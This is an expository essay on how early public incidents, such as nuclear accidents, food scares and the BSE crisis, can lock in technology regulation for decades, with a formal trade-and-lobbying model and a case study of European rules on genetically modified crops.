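# How early public incidents shape the long-run regulation of a technology

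## What it means for an incident to lock in regulation

Governments often write the rules for a new technology after something goes wrong with it. A boiler bursts, a medicine injures patients or a reactor overheats, and within a few years there is a new statute or agency, or sometimes a ban. Scholars of politics, law and economics have long studied how accidents lead to laws, but they disagree about how much the accident still shapes the law thirty years later.

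The amount of harm an incident causes is a poor guide to whether it will lock in regulation. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, killed roughly thirty-five people quickly and is projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. American coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010 alone. These figures come from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on why societies manage some technologies better than others. Yet nuclear power drew the lasting dread, and several countries banned it. Aviation grew into a mass industry even though aircraft had crashed in public since the earliest years of flight.

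Countries also respond differently to the same technology. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) noted that France relied heavily on nuclear power while the United States made limited use of it, and that European consumers openly rejected genetically altered food in 1998 while most Americans were unconcerned about it. So either the timing and drama of an early scare matter a great deal, or some difference between the countries does.

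### The vocabulary

An *incident* is an accident, near miss, scandal or scare involving a technology that becomes public, whatever harm it did. Three Mile Island counts, though it killed nobody. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two airliners passing a few metres apart. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, such as the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, which produced pictures of oiled wildlife on the Alaskan coast.

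A *crisis law* is a rule that legislators or regulators pass soon after an incident and largely because of it. The American Superfund law of 1980, for example, followed a scare over a chemical dump at Love Canal, near Niagara Falls. A *restrictive law* forbids a technology or requires official approval before anyone can use it, as medicines laws do. Many crisis laws are not restrictive, including Superfund, which mainly pays for cleaning up toxic waste.

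The remaining terms concern time. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. For example, once typists have learned one keyboard, a better one is hard to sell. *Hysteresis*, a word from physics, means a lasting effect of a temporary cause, as when iron stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. A *critical juncture* is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the one chosen is hard to undo. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe the standard picture as long periods of stability separated by brief phases of flux. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, write that critical junctures typically take different forms in different countries, so the same accident could be a turning point in one country but not in another.

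*Lock-in* occurs when a rule persists after the fear or evidence that produced it has gone, because something else now keeps it in place. For example, a ban on a food additive might survive studies clearing the additive because the makers of a substitute lobby to keep the ban. Legislators can guard against lock-in with a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it, as in a five-year moratorium.

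### Three tests

It is easy to say that an incident locked in a regulation and hard to check. The claim has to pass three tests:

1. The law would have been different without the incident.
2. The law outlasted the fear or evidence behind it.
3. Something identifiable holds the law in place.

Evidence that the law would have been different without the incident has to come from comparison, for instance with a similar country that had no such scare, or with the bills already in circulation the month before. If a bill was halfway through the legislature when the accident happened, the accident may have affected little besides when the law passed.

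A rule's age does not by itself show that an incident locked it in. Strict rules on handling plutonium are decades old, but plutonium is still dangerous, so there is still reason to keep them. The political scientist Paul Pierson also notes in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that most policies are remarkably durable, whatever their origin, so a crisis law that lasts forty years may be no more durable than other laws.

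An old regulation is locked in only if something keeps it in place. Producers may gain from the rule, or an agency may have a mandate and staff devoted to enforcing it. Courts may have built a line of rulings on it, or public opinion may have hardened. The skills and suppliers needed to revive the technology may also have disappeared, in which case repealing the rule would achieve little.

### How an incident reaches the statute book

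The usual starting point is the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate streams: problems, ready-made policy ideas, and politics, meaning who holds office and what mood prevails. A law becomes possible when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". A disaster can open the window, but it does not supply the policy ideas or the politics.

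Thomas Birkland, who has done most to develop the idea, narrowed it to events that are rare and harmful, that strike a particular place or community, and that the public and officials learn of at the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events, since only the aftermath can show whether they focused attention. In a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) judged the earlier theory too mechanical, arguing that events can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend but do not make new policy by themselves. After an event, advocates who already have a remedy hurry to attach it to the disaster while the alarm lasts, and their opponents try to delay action until discussion turns to cost. If that is right, the content of a crisis law will often come from a proposal that existed before the crisis, which makes the first test hard to pass.

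A related theory explains why policy tends to move in jumps. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* compares ordinary policymaking to a thermostat. When one lobby gains ground, its rivals mobilise and pull policy back, which is negative feedback. Occasionally, positive feedback takes over. Politicians talk about a danger because voters worry about it, voters worry more because politicians are talking, and policy changes abruptly. During these bursts, governments also create or rebuild institutions, which then settle into long-lasting routines. This may be the most important part of the theory for lock-in, because the institutions remain after the alarm has passed.

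Kuran and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, explain how the alarm grows. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Those with little information adopt what others seem to believe. Some who privately doubt the danger keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid disapproval. Each expression of fear makes the next more plausible, and the result is an "availability cascade". The same facts can lead to calm or panic, depending on the first reports.

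A cascade can also leave a lasting impression, partly because a lone doubter has little to gain from speaking up. By one account, scientists found the alleged health hazards of Love Canal essentially unfounded, yet two decades later the name still stood for poisoned land, even among people born afterward.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Kuran and Sunstein's argument. They based it on scares they considered overblown, while granting that cascades can also do good by drawing attention to neglected dangers. And a consensus that holds only because dissenters stay silent can collapse quickly. They cite second-hand smoke, which few people thought harmful in the early 1970s and most Americans thought harmful by the late 1990s. A law supported only by public fear could lose that support just as quickly.

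### Why early choices are hard to undo

Pierson prefers to define path dependence narrowly, as what economists call *increasing returns*. Each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path keeps getting harder. The broader definition, that history matters, is true but not very useful.

The standard illustration of lock-in is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. After the first draw, the share of red balls is either two-thirds or one-third. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it could settle almost anywhere, depending mostly on the early draws, which are largely luck. The path it settles on is not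 guaranteed to be the best one.

In the urn model, an early incident corresponds to an early draw, which hardly matters if the urn already holds many balls. If the urn starts with ninety red balls and ten black ones, and each drawn ball is returned with another of the same color, the first draw moves the red share from 90% to either 90.1% or 89.1%. A country with established courts, agencies and industries may be more like this fuller urn. Much of the disagreement over early incidents is about how strongly existing institutions already constrained regulation when the incident occurred.

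Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to increasing returns, meaning that an arrangement becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. Unlike an unhappy employee, who can look for another job, a firm that dislikes a law can escape it only by leaving the country. Changing the law takes a coalition, and each potential member waits to see whether the others will join. Meanwhile, people train for the existing rules and build organisations around them. Those in power can use their position to strengthen their own side. There are no prices to show when a law is failing, politicians focus on the short term, and most constitutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

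The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, holds that a technology is easy to steer before anyone knows its harms and hard to steer afterwards. Early on, its effects are unclear because few people use it. By the time they are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and change, in Collingridge's words, "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

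An early incident seems to reveal a technology's risks while the technology still has few defenders. A small accident in year five might therefore shape the law more than a large one in year fifty, even though a single accident may be a bad guide to the technology's real risks.

The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, many new machines do harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust or chemical waste, and regulators understand how a pollutant behaves whatever emits it. The dilemma is worse for technologies with loose boundaries, where one name covers many different activities. The article's examples include genetically modified organisms and artificial intelligence. A law that defines its scope by such a name is liable to restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

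### Strict law, permissive law and the technology itself

Permissive law can become locked in too, although people usually use the term for strict law. Americans had put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up, and by then car use had the backing of an industry and the driving public. Controls eventually caught up, so this case was more a long delay than a permanent lock-in.

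Lock-in can also occur mainly in a technology's investment and public image, with legislation playing only a secondary role. *Technology lock-in accidents*, a blog post on reactor history, uses the example of the light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. The American industry settled on that design, and the regulator wrote its licensing requirements around it. In the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had worked on a molten-salt reactor, which runs at atmospheric pressure and so avoids the risk of a steam explosion. A company that wants to build one commercially now faces at least ten years of certification. The post's claim that the abandoned design was safer and cheaper is overconfident, and critics dispute it, but the main point, that rules written for one design disadvantage every other, does not depend on that claim.

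A bad public image can hold back a technology much as a rule would. If customers refuse a product or lenders will not finance it, the technology stalls even though it is legal. A count of statutes alone will miss this effect, though it would also be a mistake to blame regulators for every stalled technology.

### The trouble with famous cases

The best-known examples are famous because they ended in restriction. Nearly every restricted technology has a scare in its past, so looking only at those technologies cannot show how often a scare leads to restriction. Estimating that more important figure also requires counting the incidents that did not lead to restriction.

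Good counts of this kind are easier to find for natural disasters than for technologies. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, studied Swiss flood policy from 1848 to 2020. They found three fundamental changes of approach and linked each to a major flood, but Switzerland had thirteen major floods in that period, and the other ten led to no such change. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people and led only to minor legal adjustments. The three floods linked to fundamental changes, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, were the costliest, but change also needed a group of people who already wanted it. Press and parliamentary attention made little consistent difference.

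*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries and found that neither the number nor the severity of natural hazards predicted better policy on disaster risk. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. The study relied on governments' ratings of their own progress, on a five-point scale and over only eight years, so it could easily have missed a rare, deep reform.

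In a climate-policy model by Galanis and colleagues (2026), moderate disasters can prompt action, while extreme ones strain public finances and hold policy back even as public concern rises. This result probably applies poorly to a technology scare that destroys no wealth. Floods are also an imperfect stand-in for technologies because legislatures cannot ban floods. Still, these studies should lower a reader's initial estimate of how often an incident changes the law.

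### Three views, and why AI raises the question

There are three competing explanations of how early incidents affect later regulation. The first is that even a temporary scare can lock in the law for decades if it comes early. This idea now has a formal model of hysteresis behind it. The second is that incidents mostly speed up changes already under way. The third is that institutions determine the outcome, and the same accident will produce different laws in different places.

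The question has come up for AI because the public has begun to learn of AI incidents, including the one that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, while much of the law that will govern AI is still unwritten. Part of the debate concerns *warning shots*, AI incidents serious enough to alarm the public or governments but well short of catastrophe. Another part concerns *incident reporting*, the practice of telling a regulator, other firms or the public about incidents, by duty or by choice, as airlines do with minor failures. If early incidents shape later regulation, a company that reports a near miss may be influencing its own regulation for a generation, and a legislature that waits for an accident will probably write its rules in the months just after one. If institutions matter more, both can worry less about the first publicized incident and more about which agencies and courts will handle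 it.

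## The view that a temporary scare can fix the law for decades

For a law to outlive the scare that produced it, it needs another source of support. *On Butterflies and Frankenstein* (Swinnen and Vandemoortele, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show how it could gain one. The two economists wanted to explain why the European Union had blocked genetically modified crops, after a run of food scares in the late 1990s, while the United States allowed them. In their model, frightened consumers bring about a ban, and producers who were indifferent to it at first end up defending it. The butterfly in the title comes from chaos theory, in which its wingbeat decides whether a hurricane forms far away.

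### The set-up

The model has two identical countries, A and B, and two periods. Both countries start out making the same good by a conventional method. In period 1 a cheaper method becomes available, but consumers somewhat dislike it, as with genetically modified seed. In each period each government either allows the cheaper method or bans it, and a ban covers imports as well as domestic production. Producers pay a one-time cost to switch methods. Each government cares about national welfare, meaning consumers' gains plus producers' profits, but it also responds to lobbying, and only producers lobby.

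The symbols are:

- **s_H and s_L**: two quality standards. The cheap method is illegal under the higher one, s_H, and legal under s_L. The gap between them, s_H − s_L, is **D**.
- **b**: the cost of quality. Making one unit to standard s costs b × s².
- **a**: the switching cost. Changing method adds a × D² to the cost of each unit, for one period only.
- **f**: the strength of consumers' aversion to the cheap method. Strictly, it is the taste for quality of the fussiest consumer, and everyone else's taste lies somewhere between f − 1 and f, spread evenly.
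- **alpha**: the producers' political weight. At zero the government counts profits and consumers' gains equally, and at one it counts profits twice.

### Period 1: consumers decide

A consumer with taste t values a unit at t × s and buys it if that exceeds the price, p. Added up over all buyers, consumers' gain is (N/2) × s × (f − p/s)², where N is the number of consumers. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a unit. That cost is b × s_H² under a ban and b × s_L² + aD² without one, since producers would have to switch. Consumers are torn between the two rules when both give them the same gain. Putting in the prices and taking square roots gives:

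√s_H × (f − b s_H) = √s_L × (f − b s_L − aD²/s_L)

Solving for f gives the threshold, the level of aversion above which consumers prefer a ban:

f = [b(s_H^1.5 − s_L^1.5) − aD²/√s_L] / (√s_H − √s_L)

The threshold is higher when quality costs more, because a ban then makes the good more expensive. It falls as the switching cost rises, because switching offsets part of the saving from the cheap method.

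At this stage, competition leaves producers with no profit on the good under either rule, so they do not lobby, and the government does what consumers want.

### Period 2: producers have something to lose

Suppose a scare has pushed A's consumers over the threshold while B's remain below it. A bans the cheap method and B allows it. B's producers switch to it, and in period 2 their unit cost falls to b × s_L² because they have already paid the switching cost. If A then lifted its ban, its producers would have to pay that cost while competing with imports from B. A's producers would lose aD² on every unit they sold, so they lobby to keep the ban.

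By contrast, the aversion threshold for A's consumers rises. The cheap product would have cost them b × s_L² + aD² in period 1, but now they could import it for b × s_L², so they would need a stronger aversion to reject it. The formula for the new threshold is the old one without the aD² term. The government lifts the ban only if consumers would gain more than (1 + alpha) times what producers would lose.

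Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let s_L = 1, s_H = 1.2 and a = b = 1. They are an illustration, not estimates for any real crop or country. D is then 0.2, switching adds 0.04 to the cost of a unit, and the period-1 threshold is about 2.88. B's aversion is 2.6 throughout, so B allows the technology. A's is 2.9 during the scare, which is just enough for a ban, and afterwards it falls to 2.6, the same as B's. A's consumers would now want a ban only above about 3.30, so they want this one lifted. With N set to 1, A's government faces this choice:

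| Country A in period 2 | Ban kept | Ban lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the good | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Consumers' gain | 1.176 | 1.280 |
| Producers' profit | 0 | −0.064 |

If the ban were lifted, consumers would gain 0.104 and producers would lose 0.064. A government with alpha = 0 lifts the ban, as it would whenever aversion is below about 2.87. A government with alpha = 1 counts the producers' loss as 0.128, so it keeps the ban until aversion falls to about 2.43. The two countries therefore now have the same tastes but opposite laws. If the scare had raised A's aversion only to 2.87, there would have been no ban.

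In this model, a scare can have a permanent effect only if it is local. If the same scare had also struck country B, both countries would have banned the technology, and no foreign industry would have gained a head start. Both governments would then have lifted their bans when aversion fell to 2.6.

Swinnen later showed, in *Some Dynamic Aspects of Food Standards*, that a standard can also persist in a country with no foreign trade. A scare produces the standard, firms spend money to meet it, and meeting it is cheap from then on. But consumers and firms both gain from keeping this standard, so the lock-in is milder.

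### Permissive law locks in the same way

In the model, early acceptance can also keep a technology legal after consumers turn against it. Suppose that A's aversion is 3.6 in both periods, while B's is 2.6 in period 1 and then rises to 3.6. A bans the technology from the start. B allows it, and B's producers switch to it before aversion rises. At 3.6, B's consumers want a ban, because their aversion is above 3.30. But a ban would force B's producers to switch back while facing imports from A, whose producers never left the conventional method. With alpha = 1, B's government keeps the technology legal until aversion passes about 4.07. Even with alpha = 0, it does so until about 3.68, because producers' losses are part of national welfare.

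Before anyone has adopted the technology, aversion of 2.88 is enough for a ban, but the threshold rises to 4.07 once an industry has grown up around it and a neighbour still makes the conventional product. This difference is the best formal support for the idea that early incidents matter more than late ones.

Some permissive policies have created their own defenders. In a study of American presidential orders, Foster describes how the Obama administration told federal law enforcement not to spend resources on cannabis markets that states had legalised. A later president could undo this with a memo, and President Trump's attorney general rescinded the policy in January 2018. Two years later, federal enforcement had still not visibly resumed. By Foster's account, the policy had strengthened the groups that wanted it to continue.

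McManigal (2013) found a similar effect from early rules. A 1986 American framework for biotechnology and a 1990 British law on embryo research changed which groups had a stake in policy, and this helped produce permissive outcomes for modified crops in the United States and stem-cell research in Britain. Each country was restrictive about the other technology, for which it had no such framework. This counts against the idea that some nations are simply more cautious than others. It also counts slightly against the view that scares set the path of regulation, since both cases began with a regulatory framework rather than a scare.

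Swinnen and Vandemoortele note that the process can begin without a scare. If switching is temporarily cheaper for B's producers than for A's, perhaps because B's are near a centre of innovation, A's producers will lobby for a ban from the start. So two countries can have lastingly different laws without having had different scares.

### Chocolate and beer

Swinnen tested the idea against the history of food standards, where chocolate fits it best. In the nineteenth century, scientists found that makers were padding chocolate with cheap substitutes, some of them poisonous, which shocked the public. Britain passed laws in 1860 and 1875 that permitted harmless extra ingredients if the label listed them. France passed a law in 1910 that defined chocolate by its recipe. Manufacturers in each country invested to suit that country's rule.

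When Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined what is now the European Union in 1973, chocolate makers in the existing member states fought to keep out chocolate containing vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, or at least to stop it from being sold as "chocolate". The dispute lasted thirty years, until the European Court of Justice ruled on it in 2003. By then the poisonings were long forgotten, and the companies were using a consumer-protection rule to keep out British competitors. But the stakes were fairly low, and very few manufacturers changed their recipes once the law allowed it.

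Germany's beer purity law, which dates from 1487 in Munich, began as consumer protection, and brewers later became its strongest lobby. After the European court ordered Germany to admit foreign beers in 1987, imports rose from 1% of consumption to about 3% a decade later and about 8% after three decades. Imports would probably have risen faster if protection from competitors had been all that mattered, so German drinkers seem to have come to prefer beer brewed under the law.

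These cases show that producers can take over a rule made for other reasons, though famous survivors cannot show how often that happens.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody looks ahead, though some people would consider it realistic for governments. If the ban is lifted, A's producers lose 0.064 only once, because after switching they are as efficient as B's. Consumers gain 0.104 in every period. A government with alpha = 1 would therefore lift the ban if it gave the next period even a quarter of the weight of the present one. Swinnen writes that the results hold as long as people discount the future to some extent, but in this example they would have to discount it very steeply. The model also doesn't specify how long a period is. If it is the few years that an industry takes to retool, a ban lasting three decades requires a long series of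 governments that all ignore what happens after the next few years.

An earlier model relaxes part of this assumption. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) began by objecting to the usual explanation of why bad policies last, that interest groups defend them. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so its past adoption doesn't help explain why it exists now. A theory of persistence therefore has to explain why a policy makes its supporters keener on it than they were before.

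They also explain persistence by switching costs. A single firm can move into a sector that the government favours at a cost of s, which here is a sum of money rather than a standard. Once it has moved, the policy is worth 2s more to it than before, because it no longer has to pay to get in and would have to pay to get out. The policy can persist even though the firm foresees all of this, so persistence does not require short-sighted firms. However, the second period is the last, so the policymaker who decides whether to keep the policy has no later gains to consider. History matters in fewer cases as s falls, and in none when s is zero. Like Swinnen and Vandemoortele's model, this one predicts that the more that firms have sunk into the existing rules, the longer the rules should last.

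The producers' motive in the 2011 model is also a bit odd. They earn nothing on the good under the ban, so if the government lifted it they could close down and be no worse off. They have a stake in the ban only because, in the model, they would stay in business at a loss without it. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because real farmers own land and machinery they cannot easily put to other uses. But the size of the stake will vary a lot between industries.

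The model also allows only a ban or no ban, whereas real governments can require labels, limit contamination, or allow a crop for animal feed but not for people. Labels matter most, because a trustworthy label lets worried consumers buy the conventional product while everyone else buys the cheaper one. Conventional producers might even charge more. Swinnen and Vandemoortele acknowledge that they left this out. The omission probably makes their model a better guide to technologies whose risks fall on bystanders, since a label doesn't protect someone who lives near a reactor.

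They also treat producers as one group, although producers' interests can conflict. A company that sells conventional pesticides may want a ban on crops that need less pesticide, while a biotechnology company wants those crops allowed, and farmers may be on either side. A ban can even benefit another industry, just as fossil-fuel companies benefited when nuclear power lost support after Chernobyl.

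### A test of the producer explanation

In June 2026 the European Parliament loosened the law on gene-edited plants. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* explains that plants whose few genetic changes could also have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional, while more heavily altered ones stay under the old rules. The largest producer groups supported the change. Thirty organisations, including the main European farm lobby, seed companies, flour millers and sugar manufacturers, signed Euroseeds' *European agri-food coalition welcomes adoption of NGT Regulation* (2026). If protected producers had been holding the old law in place, they should have opposed the change.

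The producers who objected were those who sell food as free of genetic modification. According to SAFE's *NGT regulation is a real threat to consumer protection and organic food* (2026), more than 350 companies from the organic sector, which is worth €50 billion in the EU, supported compulsory labels on all gene-edited products. In *New EU rules* (2026), VLOG, the German association for GMO-free food, complained about the loss of labelling. European Coordination Via Campesina, a federation of small farmers, wrote in *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026) that the EU was sacrificing the GMO-free sector.

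Some producers defended the old law, but they were a minority of the industry and lost. The companies in SAFE's count also asked for labels and traceability, which the model does not include.

Swinnen and Vandemoortele could reply with their 2011 argument that European producers would stop resisting once they could change technology without losing sales to imports. Gene editing may be such a case, because European seed companies hope to use it themselves. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test unless producers' switching costs are measured beforehand. Otherwise, one can infer that the costs are high whenever producers defend a ban and that they have fallen whenever producers abandon it.

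### Other things that can hold a law in place

Producers are only one candidate, and the same European laws offer several others.

*Voting rules* can keep a law in place without majority support. In the EU, once the food-safety agency has given a favourable opinion on a modified crop, representatives of the member states vote on whether to approve it. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) examined these votes from 2003 to 2015 and described the result as a gridlock. Mühlböck and Tosun found that public opinion, party politics and the interests of particular sectors all influenced how countries voted. The agency was not the obstacle here, which counts against the common idea that regulators cling to restrictive rules to protect their own jobs.

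Courts can extend an old law to techniques that did not exist when legislators wrote it. In 2018, as Holt recounts in a student thesis, the EU's highest court ruled that certain gene-editing techniques fell under the existing rules for modified organisms. The ruling did not require any company to lobby for it. After such a ruling, the law's opponents need new legislation.

Campaign groups can care about a law without having a sunk investment. Tiberghien and Papic describe how coalitions of campaigners and small member states used the EU's institutional stalemate to shape policy on genetically modified crops. Swinnen concedes that leaving such groups out of the analysis is an important limitation. Their influence seems to depend on the voting rules, because a determined minority has far more power in a deadlock than under simple majority voting.

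Inattention may be the most underrated explanation for why laws outlast the scares behind them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced more than 800 American state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. Whether a proposal narrowly passes or fails is largely luck, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of passing. Passing raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff attributes this mainly to people no longer thinking about the issue after the vote.

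This is strong evidence that a chance event can fix policy for a very long time, even without a lobby. It applies less well to technologies that stay in the news. Few voters keep thinking about an old referendum, but every new reactor or modified crop gives them a reason to reopen the argument.

Opinion can also follow the law. If a government bans something, people may reasonably infer that it is dangerous, and they never get the chance to find out otherwise. Swinnen and Vandemoortele show that this would strengthen their result. In the worked example, if the ban itself kept A's aversion at 2.9, even a government with alpha = 0 would keep the ban. But this is a problem for the idea of lock-in, which requires the fear to have gone. A law that keeps people afraid is still popular, and an outsider would have trouble telling it from one that reflects what voters want.

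These forces call for different remedies. Compensation for switching, or time to adapt, might win over producers but would do nothing about a voting deadlock. A sunset clause works well against inattention because it forces a new vote, but organised producers would lobby for renewal. Several forces will often operate at once. Burns (2012) attributes the state of EU biotechnology policy to institutions building on a relatively small early decision, which is compatible with producers having helped.

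### What would refute the view

The claim that a temporary scare can fix the law for decades would fail if countries with no scare adopted similar laws at about the same time. It would also fail if bans usually disappeared within a few years of the fear fading, or if opinion surveys showed that the fear had never faded. If late scares, in industries that were already large, changed the law as often as early ones, there would be little reason to worry about early incidents in particular.

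The broader claim could be true even if the producer explanation is wrong. The producer explanation predicts that producers who were indifferent before a ban will defend it afterwards, that rules will last longest where firms have spent the most adapting to them, and that bans will be weaker where no foreign rival has a head start. Researchers could test all three predictions if someone recorded what producers wanted before the scare. Swinnen and Vandemoortele cite one such record by the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, who found that European farmers became more opposed to modified crops after the food scares. Their model predicts this, though farmers may also have changed their minds because their customers did.

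## The strongest example: genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is the best-documented case of early scares that seem to have shaped the law for decades. Seed companies alter the genes of these crops in the laboratory so that, for example, soybeans survive a weedkiller or maize produces its own insecticide. American farmers adopted them quickly from 1996, while European farmers planted hardly any. Oddly, Europe's scares were about beef, blood and chickens, not genetic modification.

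### Two legal systems older than the scares

The American government made its main choice in 1986, in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It decided that existing laws were mostly adequate and divided the work among the agencies that already regulated food, farming and pesticides. Patterson and Josling explain in *Regulating Biotechnology* that, under this approach, a modified tomato faces the same safety criteria as one bred by crossing plants or irradiating seeds. *Trading Uncertainties* (Jasanoff, 2008) calls this regulating the product rather than the process. Leading American molecular biologists had presented genetic engineering as precise and predictable, which suited an administration that already favoured deregulation.

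Europe had also judged products rather than processes in the early 1980s, but it later switched to judging processes. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) applied to organisms with genetic material "altered in a way that does not occur naturally". A company needed written consent, based on an environmental risk assessment, before planting even a field trial. To sell a modified crop, it applied to one country, which had 90 days to endorse or reject the application. The other governments then had 60 days to object. If the governments could not agree, the decision passed to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a committee of national representatives. A government could also provisionally ban an approved crop if it had reason to think the crop was dangerous.

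Patterson and Josling date the legal split to the mid-1980s, about a decade before the food scares reached their height. But European law was not especially restrictive at first. Tiberghien and Papic (2006), in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, note that European governments accepted the international view that modified crops needed no stricter treatment than conventional ones, and that the EU began approving them for eating and planting in 1996. It granted 18 authorisations under the directive. Vogel and Cadot (2001), in *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute*, add that Europe and the United States assessed risk in broadly similar ways, and that Europe did not set out to be stricter.

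### Beef, soybeans and supermarkets

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed made from animal remains. For years British ministers insisted that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal human brain disease, probably from infected cattle. By April 2015 doctors had confirmed 229 human cases worldwide, 177 of them in Britain.

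In late 1996, American ships arrived in European ports with the first harvest to include modified soybeans. These made up only about 2% of the American crop, but exporters had mixed them with the rest, and soy goes into more than half of all processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which products contained them. According to *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006), this made it much easier for Greenpeace to run its first Europe-wide campaign against modified food, which portrayed American corporations as forcing a possibly dangerous product on consumers.

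In December 1996 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, although few governments supported it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize in early 1997. The EU's scientific committees found the bans unjustified that April, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, declined to lift them.

Supermarkets often moved before governments did. Two Austrian chains declared their products free of modified ingredients in late 1996, and the British frozen-food retailer Iceland did the same for its own brand in early 1998. The largest withdrawal followed a scandal over Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist who said on British television in 1998 that he had evidence of harm from modified food and promptly lost his job. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and modified food was the lead story in the British news for more than a week.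 All the big British retailers then promised to remove modified ingredients from their own brands. Within weeks, several continental chains had joined Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer in an association to do the same, and modified food had become very hard to sell, though it was still legal.

### From a moratorium to permanent rules

By June 1999 the EU had not approved a modified crop for over a year, BioCentury reported in *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). At a meeting that month, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The German environment minister, quoted in Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999), said that ministers could not legally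 call this a moratorium, but that it would be one in practice.

The halt had no basis in the 1990 directive. CORDIS reported in *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* that the Commission was still reviewing applications from some of the same countries that were now calling for a moratorium.

A new directive replaced the old one in 2001. It required companies to monitor crops after approval, limited how long an approval lasted, and included the *precautionary principle*, which lets authorities act against a plausible danger before it has been proved. The governments had promised to end the moratorium once the law was stricter, but then said they also needed rules on labelling and traceability, which came in 2003. Companies had to track every modified ingredient along the food chain and label it even if no modified DNA remained in the finished product, as with refined oil. Approvals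 resumed in May 2004 with a maize from the Swiss company Syngenta.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled that Europe had kept a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, that this had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments (WTO, 2006). But the panel had not examined whether the crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale, as *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) pointed out when the interim report appeared. Europe could therefore accept the ruling and keep its laws.

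### How a scare about beef could affect soybeans

Shoppers cannot test whether a soybean is safe, so they have to rely on officials and scientists. After March 1996 these were hard to believe, because they had said that beef was safe. Modified soy also resembled the BSE case in that it came from industrial farming, experts vouched for it, and it offered shoppers no obvious benefit. People could therefore become more worried about genetic modification without any new information about it.

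Vogel and Cadot describe a second route, through politicians' fear of blame. In the 1980s French haemophiliacs received blood products contaminated with HIV while officials delayed precautions. When the scandal broke, prosecutors charged senior figures, and some went to prison. After that, a minister risked far more by approving a product that turned out to be unsafe than by delaying it. Ministers might therefore have become more cautious even if voters had not cared about genetically modified soybeans.

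The scares also changed who made policy. In February 1997 the European Parliament threatened to censure the Commission over its handling of BSE, and the Commission responded by giving consumer and environmental policy more weight.

Another scare came in the spring of 1999, when dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, got into Belgian animal feed and then into chickens and eggs. Shops across Europe cleared Belgian food from their shelves, and the Belgian government fell. The moratorium declaration came within weeks. Its text, reproduced in eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), gave "the need to restore public and market confidence" as one reason. This is fairly direct evidence that governments were responding to a loss of trust, though it doesn't show how much of that loss came from BSE or dioxin.

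Opinion data also partly support the link. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of British people strongly opposed to modified food rose from 29% to 40%. Around 2000, 90% of Americans believed what their agriculture department told them about biotechnology, while only 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators. But without comparable figures from before 1996, nobody can say how much of that gap the scares caused.

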